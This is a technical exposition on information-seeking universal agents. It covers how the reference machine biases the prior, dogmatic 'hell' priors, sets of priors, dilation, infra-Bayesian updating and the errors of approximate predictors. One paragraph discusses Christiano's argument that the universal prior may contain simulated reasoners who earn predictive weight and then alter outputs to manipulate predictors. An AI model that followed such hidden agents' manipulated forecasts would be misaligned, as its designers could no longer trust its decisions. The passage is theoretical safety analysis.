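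Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation instead. Some caution about outcomes an agent cannot predict is reasonable, since it can't steer towards the good ones, but this supports expecting average results, which is a much weaker assumption than the worst case. For an agent that plans to learn, rescaling each environment's forecasts seems the better default. If an action has a real chance of destroying the agent, the designer can include destruction as an explicit percept, so that its probability does not depend on which programs stop producing output.

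## When the prior itself is uncertain

Two agents can follow the same rules for prediction and planning and still choose different experiments if they measure program length on different reference machines. A compiler is a prefix that lets one universal machine imitate another. If the compilers between two machines are at most c bits long in both directions, switching machines changes each prior weight by at most a factor of 2^c.

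For prediction, the change adds at most c bits to the bound on total error, however long the agent runs. Bayesians often cite long-run results like this when critics call their priors subjective. But in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen recall from earlier work that the short run is often of more interest than the limit, and this applies to an agent choosing an action now.

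If the weights of the three earlier environments, always-0, always-1 and random, change from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the expected gain of LOOK falls from 0.704 bits to 0.102. The ratio of the first weight to each of the others rises from 2 to 98, which is equivalent to changing the difference in program length by less than 6 bits. An agent like BayesExp with an exploration threshold of 0.2 bits would explore under the old weights and stop under the new ones. Planning further ahead wouldn't help, because no plan has an expected gain above the entropy of the new weights, 0.161 bits.

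A reward-seeking agent can get stuck permanently on a worse action. Suppose a 1 is worth a point and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Under the new weights, LOOK returns a 1 with probability 0.015, so an agent that chooses it over FLIP gives up 0.485 points on average. Learning the truth would add at most 0.005 points to each later step on average, or 0.045 points in total after discounting. The agent therefore always chooses FLIP, as an agent that planned only one step ahead did under the old weights. If the always-1 environment is the true one, the agent forever earns half the reward it could have earned, because of a six-bit difference between machines.

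### Priors that forbid exploration

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much a badly chosen universal machine can harm an agent. The first construction, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, is a machine that reads m extra random bits before each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. In the example, one extra bit would decide whether the machine swaps LOOK and FLIP. Both actions would then return a 0 with probability 9/16, so a reward-seeker would have no reason to prefer either. Nor would an information-seeker, because the expected gain of each is 0.364 bits. The machine is plainly contrived, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the effect disappears if the agent lives longer than m steps.

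The second construction, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. Choose any computable policy π and a small number ε, and let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, it sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + ε/2 · ξ

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps a positive weight. ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to percepts while the agent follows π, so no percept can shift weight between them. The probability of hell stays at 1/(1+ε), which is about 99% if ε is 0.01.

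Suppose the value of a policy lies between 0 and 1. Departing from π has value at most ε/(1+ε), since the agent gets nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise. Following π has the same value as it does under ξ. If that value exceeds ε, following π is the only optimal choice, so AIXI follows it. With ε at 0.01, AIXI keeps following a policy that earns 2% of the maximum reward.

AIXI can therefore end up imitating almost any computable policy, however bad. If π predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI with this prior scores 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2. It can also stay forever with any slot machine that pays something. An agent that considers only its next reward avoids this problem in sequence prediction, because threats of future punishment don't affect its choices.

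Leike and Hutter apply their results to a measure of intelligence that Hutter had proposed with Shane Legg, a policy's expected reward under the universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the measure. If the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the highest. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

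It would help if one universal machine were the natural choice. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with short compilers more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from a trusted machine, but the trusted machine still has to be chosen. This rule may also fail to exclude dogmatic machines. With ε at 0.01, programs for the original machine need only about 7 extra bits on the dogmatic one, and the compiler in the other direction is short if π is simple.

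An agent that seeks only information is indifferent to low rewards, but the threat of hell still deters it somewhat because it would have nothing left to learn there. If ε is 0.01 and the agent would recognise hell on arrival, a single departure from π would settle whether the threat is real, giving an expected gain of about 0.08 bits.

Whether testing the threat is worth the risk depends on how the prior divides the possibilities. In Leike and Hutter's version, one environment copies the whole mixture. An agent that is 99% sure of this environment expects to learn only about 1% as much as usual by following π, so it has good reason to test the threat early. Leike adapts the proof to lists of environments that do not include the mixture. Each environment is paired with a twin that has much more prior weight, behaves identically while the agent follows π, and punishes any departure. The agent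 can then still learn which pair it is in by following π. If hell is as likely as in the first version, the agent may keep following π until it expects to learn roughly as little from doing so as from testing the threat.

With a finite-entropy prior, the guarantee for KL-KSA still applies, so an information-seeker that does not discount too steeply eventually tests the threat. But the designer can choose a prior that delays the test arbitrarily long. If ε is 0.001, the expected information gain from the test is only 0.011 bits.

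Leike and Hutter recommend adding exploration to AIXI, as BayesExp does, because BayesExp's guarantee holds on every reference machine, but they caution that such an agent has to take actions it considers very likely to be disastrous. This seems unavoidable because, until the agent departs from π, its history is the same whether "never depart from π" is a dogma or a sound warning about a cliff.

A prior might also contain a dogma that nobody designed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that some short programs simulate simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realise that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior. They could make their program's output match such a predictor's data long enough for the program to gain weight, then change the output when it suits them. Hypotheses that contain reasoners are not unusual, since the universes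 of Meulemans and colleagues include learning agents. The main objection is that this describes the data in a roundabout way. The program has to specify a universe, a place in it to read the output, and a way for the beings to select one predictor among many, none of which is needed to describe the true environment directly. Defenders reply that the beings would save bits by concentrating on predictors whose decisions matter. Which description is shorter remains an open question. Solomonoff's bound limits the harm only for actions that the agent takes, and the program would lose no weight for a false warning about an action the agent never tries.

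### A set of priors

If no single prior deserves full trust, an agent can use a set of priors. Suppose the weight of the always-0 environment can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.98, and the other two environments share the rest equally. The expected gain of LOOK then ranges from 0.704 bits when that weight is 0.5 to 0.102 bits when it is 0.98.

The minimum is at an end of the range because, for a fixed action, the gain G = H(ξ) − Σ w(ν) · H(ν) is concave in the weights. Blending forecasts makes them less certain, so the first term for a blend of two priors is at least the average of its values for each. The second term is linear, so subtracting it keeps the gain concave. Halfway along the range, at a weight of 0.74, the gain of LOOK is 0.582 bits, while the average of the two end values is 0.403.

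Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two end priors the environment is drawn from. The percept then carries information about the result of the toss as well as about the environment within each prior. The extra 0.18 bits, the excess over the average, are exactly the information about the toss.

A concave function on a line segment always has its minimum at one of the ends. Likewise, if the set of priors is a polygon or a similar shape in more dimensions, the function has a minimum at one of the corners, so an agent can find the worst case for a given plan by checking only the corners. The maximum can be in the interior; for example, if the range began at 0.4, LOOK would have its highest gain at a weight of about 0.485.

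The agent still needs a rule for choosing. Suppose another action, CHECK, reports on a separate feature of the world about which all the priors agree, and has an expected gain of 0.3 bits under each of them. Three common rules give these results, in bits:

| Rule | LOOK | CHECK | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gain in the worst case | 0.102 | 0.300 | CHECK |
| Highest average gain under the two end priors | 0.403 | 0.300 | LOOK |
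| Lowest maximum regret | 0.198 | 0.404 | LOOK |

Regret here is the best action's expected information gain minus the chosen action's, under the same prior. Choosing LOOK has a regret of 0.198 bits if the confident prior is right, and choosing CHECK has a regret of 0.404 bits if the even prior is right.

Each rule has a drawback. Averaging requires weights on the priors, which the agent was supposed not to know, and the result depends on whether it averages the gains or the priors. If CHECK were worth 0.5 bits, averaging the gains would favour CHECK, but averaging the priors first would favour LOOK, at 0.582 bits. Regret depends on every available action, so adding an action that the agent would never take can change its choice between two others.

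When the goal is information, the worst-case rule often means judging an action by a prior that already puts nearly all its probability on one answer, because such a prior gives the action its lowest gain. An agent that follows the rule out of caution therefore acts as though it knew more than it does. Minimising regret seems better here, because it counts a missed chance to learn as a loss.

### Robust expected information gain

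Worst-case reasoning is more convincing when the priors in the set differ only slightly. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, give the example of a doctor with two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition, but it gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong about 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. If the patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, both tests have an expected gain of 0.311 bits. If the chance could be anything from 40% to 60%, test A's expected gain ranges from 0.281 to 0.322 bits, while test B's never falls below 0.300, so a cautious doctor would choose test B.

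To generalise the example, Go and Isaac consider every prior q within a KL divergence r of a reference prior p. They call this collection an ambiguity set. The worst case over such a set is hard to find, because the gain is concave and the set has a curved boundary, so a search may stop at a minimum that is only local. They therefore replace the gain with a linear approximation that touches it at p:

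robust gain = minimum of Σ q(ν) · KL(ν, ξ), over all priors q with KL(q, p) ≤ r

The divergences KL(ν, ξ) use the mixture under the reference prior p, so they stay fixed as q varies. The approximation exceeds the true gain under q by the divergence between the two priors' forecasts, which is at most r. Finding the worst prior also becomes a search for a single number λ instead of one unknown per environment. In the usual case, we get the worst prior by multiplying each weight in p by 2^(−KL(ν, ξ)/λ), rescaling, and adjusting λ until the result is exactly r bits from p.

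For LOOK, the three divergences are 0.678, 1.415 and 0.047 bits. With a radius of 0.1 bits, the weights move from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to 0.475, 0.132 and 0.393, and the robust gain is 0.527 bits instead of 0.704. The added weight goes to the random environment, where the first LOOK is expected to reveal the least. The exact gain under these weights is 0.520 bits, so the approximation works well.

The linear formula is inaccurate for priors far from the original. For example, the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 are 0.859 bits from the original weights, and for them the formula gives LOOK a gain of 0.679 bits, when the true gain is 0.102 bits. The method can therefore protect an agent against small errors in its prior, but not against the choice of a reference machine that differs by several bits.

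Go and Isaac tested the score on a model of consumer preferences, using a second prior at a divergence of 0.2 from the reference. The robust score stayed below the gains under both priors, and its best experiment was different from the one with the highest ordinary gain. They also used the robust score to correct estimates made from too few samples. In a model of an A/B test, which compares two groups of participants, a radius of 0.1 reduced some large overestimates without disturbing the accurate ones. In the preference model and a model of how the body absorbs a drug, the same radius corrected too much. They give no general rule for choosing the radius, but suggest matching it to the size of the sampling error.

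### Observations that widen belief

An agent with one prior expects an observation to reduce its uncertainty. If it has a set of priors instead, an observation can widen the range of probabilities it assigns to an event, whatever the result. This is called dilation.

*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives an example. A coin lands heads with probability 1/2 on each of two tosses, but the observer has no idea how the tosses are related. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 1/2. After the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because the second toss might be certain to match the first or certain to differ from it.

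Suppose the second toss always matches the first in one environment and always differs in the other, and the weight of the matching environment may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. After the first toss, the forecast for the second widens from 0.5 to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Yet the first toss has an expected information gain of zero under every prior in the set, so the agent's beliefs about its environment haven't changed, but they now affect the forecast. Constantinos Goutis makes a similar point in a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, arguing that dilation reveals uncertainty that was there from the start. Dilation can even be a sign of a good experiment, since here the second toss has an expected gain of at least 0.722 bits after the first but would reveal nothing without it.

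Whether dilation occurs depends more on the set's shape than on its size. Suppose the set contains every prior that results from multiplying a reference prior's weights by factors between 1 and k and rescaling, which roughly describes uncertainty about the reference machine. If the odds of some group of environments are o under the reference prior, they range from o/k to o·k over the set. A percept changes o but not k, so the range can move up or down but can't widen in both directions. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that, among a broad class of sets around a uniform distribution, only those of this type are immune to dilation. The immunity covers beliefs about environments but not forecasts, as the matching coins show.

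They also find that ordinary evidence makes dilation less common. If one divides a coin's possible biases into k equal intervals and fixes only the total weight of each, a toss dilates only intervals near 1/2, and their share shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A later paper, *Divisive conditioning* (1997), shows that dilation can still persist in the limit of large samples for certain models.

### Refusing free information

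For an agent with a single prior, the value of free information is never negative, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in a proof published in 1967. An agent that waits for the observation can choose the best action for each possible result, so its expected payoff is at least as high as that of any action it could choose beforehand.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains how this fails for a worst-case reasoner. Two urns hold ten marbles each, and between them they contain ten black and ten white marbles in an unknown arrangement. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet gains 3 points if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before learning which urn the coin selected, the agent gives black a probability of exactly 1/2, so the bet is worth 1 point. After learning it, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1.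 In the worst case the agent would lose a point, so it declines to bet and gets 0. Since it can foresee this, it would give up any amount below 1 point to avoid learning which urn was selected.

The agent assumes two worst cases that can't both be true. If the coin selects the first urn, the agent assumes that the first urn is all white, and if the coin selects the second, it assumes that the second is all white. But there are only ten white marbles. An agent that could commit in advance to betting in either case would be sure of an expected payoff of 1 point.

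An information-seeker can make a similar mistake. Suppose it has two candidate priors for two hidden bits. The first prior assigns probability 1/2 to each value of the first bit and probability 1 to the second bit being 0. The second prior does the reverse. Reading both bits has an expected gain of 1 bit under either prior, but each single reading has zero gain under one of them. If the first reading returns a 0, the remaining reading still has zero gain under one prior. If each reading carries a small penalty, an agent that maximizes worst-case gain one step at a time reads nothing, although it would accept both readings as a package. Expected gains add up over the steps of a plan under any one prior, but worst-case gains do not, because the worst-case prior can differ from step to step.

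Bradley and Steele respond by replacing the worst-case rule with a more permissive one, which allows any option that no other clearly beats. This rule sometimes permits paying to avoid free information, but never requires it. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) accepts that imprecise agents may refuse information, but defends them by proving that they still treat their better-informed future selves as experts, in a sense that does not depend on any theory of how to plan a series of choices. Both replies show that imprecise beliefs are compatible with valuing evidence, but an agent that has to pick an action needs more than a set of permitted options.

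A third answer is to keep the worst-case rule and change how the agent updates. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions with imprecise hypotheses that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have helped develop since 2020, does this. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule and applies it in a working agent. When an observation rules out some branch of the future, an ordinary update discards that branch, while the infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of the payoff each hypothesis would have given there.

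In the urn example, let x be the share of black marbles in the first urn, and suppose the agent plans to bet whichever urn is selected. The bet is worth 4x − 1 with the first urn and 3 − 4x with the second. After learning that the coin selected the first urn, the agent scores betting as (4x − 1)/2 + (3 − 4x)/2, which is 1 for any x. It scores declining as 0 + (3 − 4x)/2, which is −1/2 in the worst case. It therefore bets as planned and has no reason to pay to avoid learning which urn was selected. The drawback is that its choice depends on payoffs in a branch that it knows did not happen.

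### When no hypothesis is true

Using a set of priors does not help if every environment they cover is wrong. The full universal prior avoids this problem for any computable source, but a list of environments short enough to use does not. Aryal and colleagues point out that the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no practical list can include an exact description of the world.

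Expected information gain is then still well defined, but it measures how much the agent expects to learn about which wrong hypothesis to prefer. Suppose LOOK really returns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After two LOOKs, the agent has ruled out always-0 and always-1 and is certain of the random environment, so every action has an expected gain of zero. But it still gives each result a probability of 1/2, an error of 1 bit at every step. It could predict the whole sequence if its list of hypotheses included the alternating pattern. An expected gain of zero shows only that no action would help the agent distinguish between the hypotheses it still considers possible.

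The reverse can also happen. Suppose the coin is really fair, but the agent still believes it favours one side with probability 3/4, without knowing which. Each head multiplies the agent's odds in favour of heads by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails drifts at random, so after 10,000 tosses it is typically around 100, and the agent is almost completely certain of one of two false hypotheses. While it is this confident, its forecasts have an error of 0.21 bits per toss. But the difference keeps returning to zero, and each time it does, the next toss brings another 0.189 bits of information gain. The agent expected to learn at most 1 bit in total, yet its one-step gains add up without limit. Gains that keep far exceeding expectations are a useful warning that the agent's hypotheses may not include the true one.

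One remedy is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines a hypothesis as a rule that assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions. The hypothesis is true if the world always stays within the set, however it behaves there, so several hypotheses can be true at once. For a robot in a kitchen, a hypothesis could give exact probabilities for how objects move but only a wide set of distributions for what people do. In the LOOK example, if a round consists of two LOOKs, the hypothesis "each pair contains exactly one 1" is true and does not specify the order.

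To learn such hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast whenever it lies outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts kept falling outside a true hypothesis's set, its bettor would eventually have more than this total, which is impossible. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits when the market's reward forecast is too high. Without this bettor, a forecast of 0.9 would be consistent with a true hypothesis that guarantees at least 0.7, even if the real reward were always 0.8.

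The resulting guarantee resembles Solomonoff's. In each round, the error relative to a hypothesis is the squared Hellinger distance (which ranges from 0 to 1) between the forecast and the nearest distribution in that hypothesis's set. With N hypotheses, the total error relative to any true one is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, however many rounds there are. For 1,000 hypotheses and a δ of 1%, the limit is 12.2. The algorithm needs a finite list of hypotheses, or one that a finite list can approximate closely, so the result does not carry over directly to the universal prior.

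Appel and Kosoy's agent also needs information, but only as much as its decisions require. It chooses actions so that its observations would tend to rule out any hypothesis under which it would be doing badly. A hypothesis that allows anything to happen can never be ruled out, but it also guarantees only a very low payoff, so the agent can't fall far short of it. An infra-Bayesian version of information gain would need a new definition, because the theory uses one fixed payoff function to score each history, while the information gained from a history varies with the prior.

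Aryal and colleagues' experiments show both the benefits and the drawbacks of such caution. In one, an agent chooses between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also has a small chance of a catastrophic 1,000-point loss. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worst case. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, the Bayesian agent had a median regret of 610 points and suffered a catastrophic loss in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent's figures were 9.6 points and 4%, the same as those of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 points, about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

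In another experiment, the payout probabilities could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first kept paying more, because it assumes an adversary could lower the first machine's probability at the next step. Under that assumption, past results don't help predict the next step, so exploration has no value. The assumption is reasonable against a real opponent, but an agent that made it everywhere would never learn anything, so the designer must choose which parts of the world to treat as stable enough to learn about.

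## Computing the predictor and the errors of approximation

The calculations so far used exact probabilities, but no computer can supply these for the universal prior, so a working agent has to use estimates. Small errors in these estimates usually have little effect on predictions, but they matter more for expected information gain because it is a difference between entropies, and the error in that difference can be larger than the gain the agent is looking for.

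### What a program can approach

A program can approximate M(x) from below, with estimates that only ever rise. For most of the other quantities an agent needs, the best one can hope for is limit computability, which means that a program keeps revising its answer and converges, without any way to tell when it is close. Leike and Hutter classify the main quantities by this standard, assuming a finite lifetime for the information-seeking agent:

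| Quantity | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| M(x), the probability of a string | Converge from below |
| M's forecast for the next symbol | Converge, with estimates that rise and fall |
| M after Solomonoff normalisation | Converge, with estimates that rise and fall |
| M without the programs that print only finitely many symbols | On some reference machines, not even converge |
| An information-seeking policy within a fixed margin of the best | Converge |
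| The best information-seeking policy | No known program converges |

Leike and Hutter show that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below. They use a sequence in which every symbol appears twice and M repeatedly leaves some probability unassigned at the second copy. Consider a predictor that copies M's forecast for each first copy and assigns probability 1 to each second copy. If a program could approximate M's forecasts from below, it could do the same for this predictor, so M would have to dominate the predictor. But M's probability for the sequence equals the predictor's probability multiplied by all of M's forecasts for the second copies. Those forecasts fall short of 1 by a fixed amount infinitely often, so their product shrinks to zero and M can't dominate the predictor.

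The proof for the fourth row of the table constructs a reference machine. For each number n, the machine has a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then works through an endless series of searches and prints another zero whenever one succeeds. The program prints forever only if every search succeeds, and Leike and Hutter choose the searches so that no program can determine, even in the limit, whether this happens for every n. The machine's other programs come in pairs with opposite outputs, so they contribute equally to the string of n + 1 ones and a zero and to the opposite string, n + 1 zeros and a one. After removing the programs with finite output, the first string is more probable than the second by 2^(−n−2) if the program for n prints forever, and equally probable if it doesn't. A program that converged on both probabilities would therefore determine in the limit whether the program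 for each n prints forever, which is impossible.

The last two rows differ because of ties. If two actions have the same expected gain, their estimates converge, but which one is higher may keep changing, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate might never settle on one. If the agent can accept a loss of 0.01 bits, the program can keep its current choice until the other action's estimate is more than 0.005 bits higher. Once the estimates have nearly converged, it will switch at most once more.

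Leike and Hutter use the same idea to make BayesExp limit computable. At step t, their version follows either a reward-seeking policy within 2⁻ᵗ of the best or an information-seeking policy within half the exploration threshold of the best. These margins shrink to zero, so the agent remains weakly asymptotically optimal. They leave open whether the original BayesExp, which requires exactly optimal policies, is limit computable, but they expect it is not.

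### Convergence without a deadline

An agent has to act at a particular time, but limit computability gives no estimate of the error at that time. A general method for bounding the error would make M computable, because a program could run until the bound was small enough. The earlier proof that M is not computable, which constructs a sequence that contradicts M's forecasts, therefore rules out such a method.

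The same construction works against any computable substitute for M. For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence in which the predictor assigns every symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so it never learns the sequence. If the predictor's program is 10,000 bits long, the sequence has a complexity of little more than 10,000 bits. M's total error on the sequence is therefore at most about that much, and M eventually predicts it almost perfectly.

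Suppose an agent is estimating M's forecast of the next bit after a string x. The programs that have printed x and then a 0 have a total weight of 0.006, and those that have printed x and then a 1 have a total weight of 0.002, so the current estimate gives a 0 a probability of 3/4. But programs with a further weight of 0.010 are still running and could print x followed by either bit. If they all print x and then a 1, the probability of a 0 will drop to 1/3. If they all print x and then a 0, it will rise to 8/9. The entropy of the forecast could therefore be anything from 0.50 bits to 1 bit.

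Running the programs for longer narrows this range but never reduces it to a single value, because no algorithm can identify all the programs that will never print anything more. An agent that waited for certainty would never act, so it has to ignore the unfinished programs or guess what they will do.

Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal model. That seems right for a theoretical ideal, but it's a very weak requirement for an agent, because an estimate of expected gain that has been stable for a year can still change tomorrow when a short program finally produces output.

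### When the predictor gives only forecasts

Many practical predictors, including neural networks, return a forecast without a list of environments or their weights, so even an excellent predictor may not let an agent calculate the expected gain G. G is the forecast's entropy minus the noise, and the agent can't tell from the forecast alone how much of the entropy is noise.

A partial remedy is to use the measure mentioned earlier, the information that the next percept carries about later ones. Write e for the next percept, f for the percepts that follow under some chosen plan, and I for mutual information. The information that e carries about the environment ν and the later percepts together can be split in two ways:

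I(e; ν) + I(e; f | ν) = I(e; f) + I(e; ν | f)

The first term is G. The second is what e would reveal about f to someone who already knew the environment. If this is zero, meaning that within each environment the later percepts don't depend on e, then

G = I(e; f) + I(e; ν | f) ≥ I(e; f)

An agent can calculate I(e; f) from forecasts alone, which gives it a lower bound on G. In the example with the actions LOOK and FLIP, the agent first forecasts the result of a second LOOK without knowing the result of the first. This forecast has an entropy of 0.954 bits. The agent then makes a new forecast for each possible first result. The probability of a second 0 is 0.9 after a 0 and 1/6 after a 1, so these forecasts have entropies of 0.469 and 0.650 bits. Their average, weighted by the probabilities of the first results (5/8 and 3/8), is 0.537 bits. Apart from rounding, the difference is the 0.418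 bits given earlier, so the first LOOK must have an expected gain of at least that much.

Adding more LOOKs to the plan brings the bound closer to the true gain of 0.704 bits:

| Number of later LOOKs | Lower bound on the gain of the first LOOK (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.578 |
| 5 | 0.658 |
| 10 | 0.702 |

With one later LOOK, the bound is 0.287 bits below the true gain. This difference is the term I(e; ν | f), the information the first LOOK would still give an agent that already knew the result of the second. For FLIP followed by any action, the bound and the true gain are both zero.

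The bound depends on which later actions the agent chooses. LOOK followed by FLIP gives a bound of zero, because the first percept doesn't help to predict a coin toss. The agent therefore has to search for the later plan that gives the highest bound, and evaluating each candidate takes a lot of computation. With two possible percepts and ten later LOOKs, the agent has to compute a forecast after each of 2,047 imagined histories.

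The condition on the later percepts is a more serious limitation. Suppose the device stores the result of each FLIP, and a second action, REPLAY, returns it. The results of FLIP and REPLAY then have a mutual information of 1 bit, but the agent still learns nothing from FLIP about which of the three environments it is in. The bound fails because the second term on the left-hand side of the identity is now 1 bit. A predictor without environments can't calculate this term, and in general no method can recover it from the forecasts alone, because different lists of environments can give the same forecasts but different gains.

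The calculation also assumes that the predictor's forecasts are consistent with one another. For repeated LOOKs, the present forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the agent expects to make after the next percept, a requirement called the martingale property. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that large language models systematically violate this property.

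Suppose a network correctly gives the first LOOK a 5/8 chance of returning 0, and gives the second a 0.9 chance of returning 0 after a 0 and a 0.3 chance after a 1. The average of the last two, weighted by the chances of the first LOOK's results, is 0.675, when it should be 0.625. The mutual information between the two LOOKs is then 0.331 bits if the agent uses 0.625 as its initial forecast for the second LOOK, and 0.286 bits if it uses 0.675. The network's forecasts do not determine which initial forecast to use.

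### How forecast errors spread

An error of one percentage point in a forecast is usually harmless for prediction, but it can have a large effect on entropy. If an event has zero probability and a predictor gives it 1%, the entropy rises from zero to 0.081 bits, the largest change that an error of this size can cause in a two-way forecast. If the true probability is 50%, a forecast of 51% lowers the entropy by only 0.0003 bits. The calculated information gain is therefore most sensitive to these errors when the agent is nearly certain, which is also when the remaining gains are small and it has to decide whether to stop exploring.

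Suppose again that the agent gives the always-0, always-1 and random environments weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. LOOK has a 1.5% chance of returning a 1, and its expected gain is 0.102 bits. If the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 0.5% instead, subtracting the correct 0.01 bits of noise leaves an apparent gain of 0.035 bits. If it gives 2.5%, the apparent gain is 0.159 bits. An agent that explores whenever the expected gain exceeds 0.05 bits would stop in the first case and continue in the second.

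The three formulas for expected gain, which agree when the probabilities are exact, respond differently to errors. Suppose the agent has the environments' forecasts and weights, perhaps for a sample of environments, but uses an approximate mixture ρ in place of ξ. The divergence formula then gives

Σ w(ν) · KL(ν, ρ) = G + KL(ξ, ρ)

The divergence formula can overestimate the gain but never underestimate it, and its error is usually much smaller than the entropy formula's. In the example, the apparent gain would be 0.112 bits with a forecast of 0.5% and 0.106 bits with a forecast of 2.5%. The divergence formula seems the better choice whenever the agent has the environments' forecasts, but its result is infinite if ρ gives zero probability to a percept that could occur.

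Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study the same decomposition over a whole sequence. They assume that training produces a predictor whose total KL divergence from the ideal mixture, averaged over sequences the mixture generates, is at most η bits. Averaged over environments weighted by the prior, the predictor's KL error exceeds the mixture's by exactly this divergence, and so by at most η. The mixture's average error is the expected information gain from watching the sequence, so the predictor's average error overestimates that gain by at most η.

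The extra error can be far greater in a single environment. Li and Teng prove that it can reach the order of η/w(μ) in infinitely many computable environments. They pick an environment that always begins with a string to which the mixture gives a very low probability. After that string, they replace a long run of the mixture's forecasts with even odds. The change adds little error on average because the string is so rare, but it worsens every forecast in the run in the chosen environment.

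For a string with probability 2⁻²⁰ and an η of 0.01 bits, the run can last 10,485 steps. The exact mixture's total expected error in an environment with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ is at most 20 bits. During the run, the approximate predictor makes a fully predictable environment look like coin tosses. A surprise-seeking agent would seek out that environment, and an agent using the mutual-information bound would conclude it had nothing to learn there.

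Li and Teng's results concern passive prediction. An agent that chooses its actions in order to learn probably faces a harder problem, because it may seek out histories that were rare or absent in training.

Li and Teng show that if the mix of environments changes but no environment becomes more than C times as common as in training, the average extra error is at most of the order of log C + C · η. Changing the reference machine is one such shift. If each environment's program length differs by at most c bits between the two machines, C can be as large as 4ᶜ, which is 4,096 for a difference of six bits. With that C and an η of 0.01 bits, C · η is about 41 bits.

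A designer could tighten the bound for an important group of environments by drawing a larger fraction λ of the training sequences from it, because the bound then depends on λ instead of the group's original prior weight w. For a group that makes up one millionth of the prior, η/w is 10,000 bits when η is 0.01. Giving the group 1% of the training data reduces this term to 1 bit, if the trained predictor approximates the new mixture as closely as it did the old one. The added sequences could include histories in which an agent performs unusual experiments, though the designer would have to choose the experiments in advance.

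A predictor trained on a finite sample can again give zero probability to a possible event, because that event was missing from the sample. Li and Teng show that the expected KL divergence can therefore be infinite however many sequences the predictor has seen. Blending 1% of an even forecast into every prediction prevents this and adds at most 0.015 bits to the KL error per step. But it also raises the entropy of a forecast that is certain of one of two outcomes from zero to 0.045 bits, so the agent would always seem to have a little left to learn.

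### Estimating gains by simulation

When there are too many environments to sum over, an agent can average over a sample of them instead. But expected information gain contains the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a noisy average is biased. An estimate with one average inside another is called a nested Monte Carlo estimate, and repeating the outer calculation more times does not remove this bias.

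Suppose a simulator returns only random percepts, without their probabilities. The agent draws many environments and simulates ten FLIPs in each. It estimates the entropy within each environment from that environment's frequencies of 0s and 1s, and the mixture's entropy from all the results together. The combined frequencies are close to even, so the estimated mixture entropy is close to 1 bit. But ten tosses of a fair coin usually split unevenly, so the estimated entropy within an environment averages only 0.924 bits. The agent concludes that FLIP has an expected gain of 0.076 bits, when the true gain is zero.

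This is slightly more than PEEK's true gain of 0.070 bits in the covered-sensor example. The estimate for PEEK would also be too high, so the agent may still rank the two actions correctly. But an agent that stops exploring when the estimated gain falls below 0.05 bits would never stop flipping. Simulating 100 FLIPs per environment reduces the bias to about 0.007 bits.

If the simulator returns exact probabilities for each sampled environment, the estimate can be biased downward instead. With a sample of one environment, the mixture and the environment are the same, so every action appears to have a gain of zero. With two, the estimate for LOOK averages 0.367 bits, and with ten it averages about 0.65 bits, below the true value of 0.704. A small sample often leaves out environments that would have assigned different probabilities to the observations, so the estimate omits some of the information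 the agent could gain.

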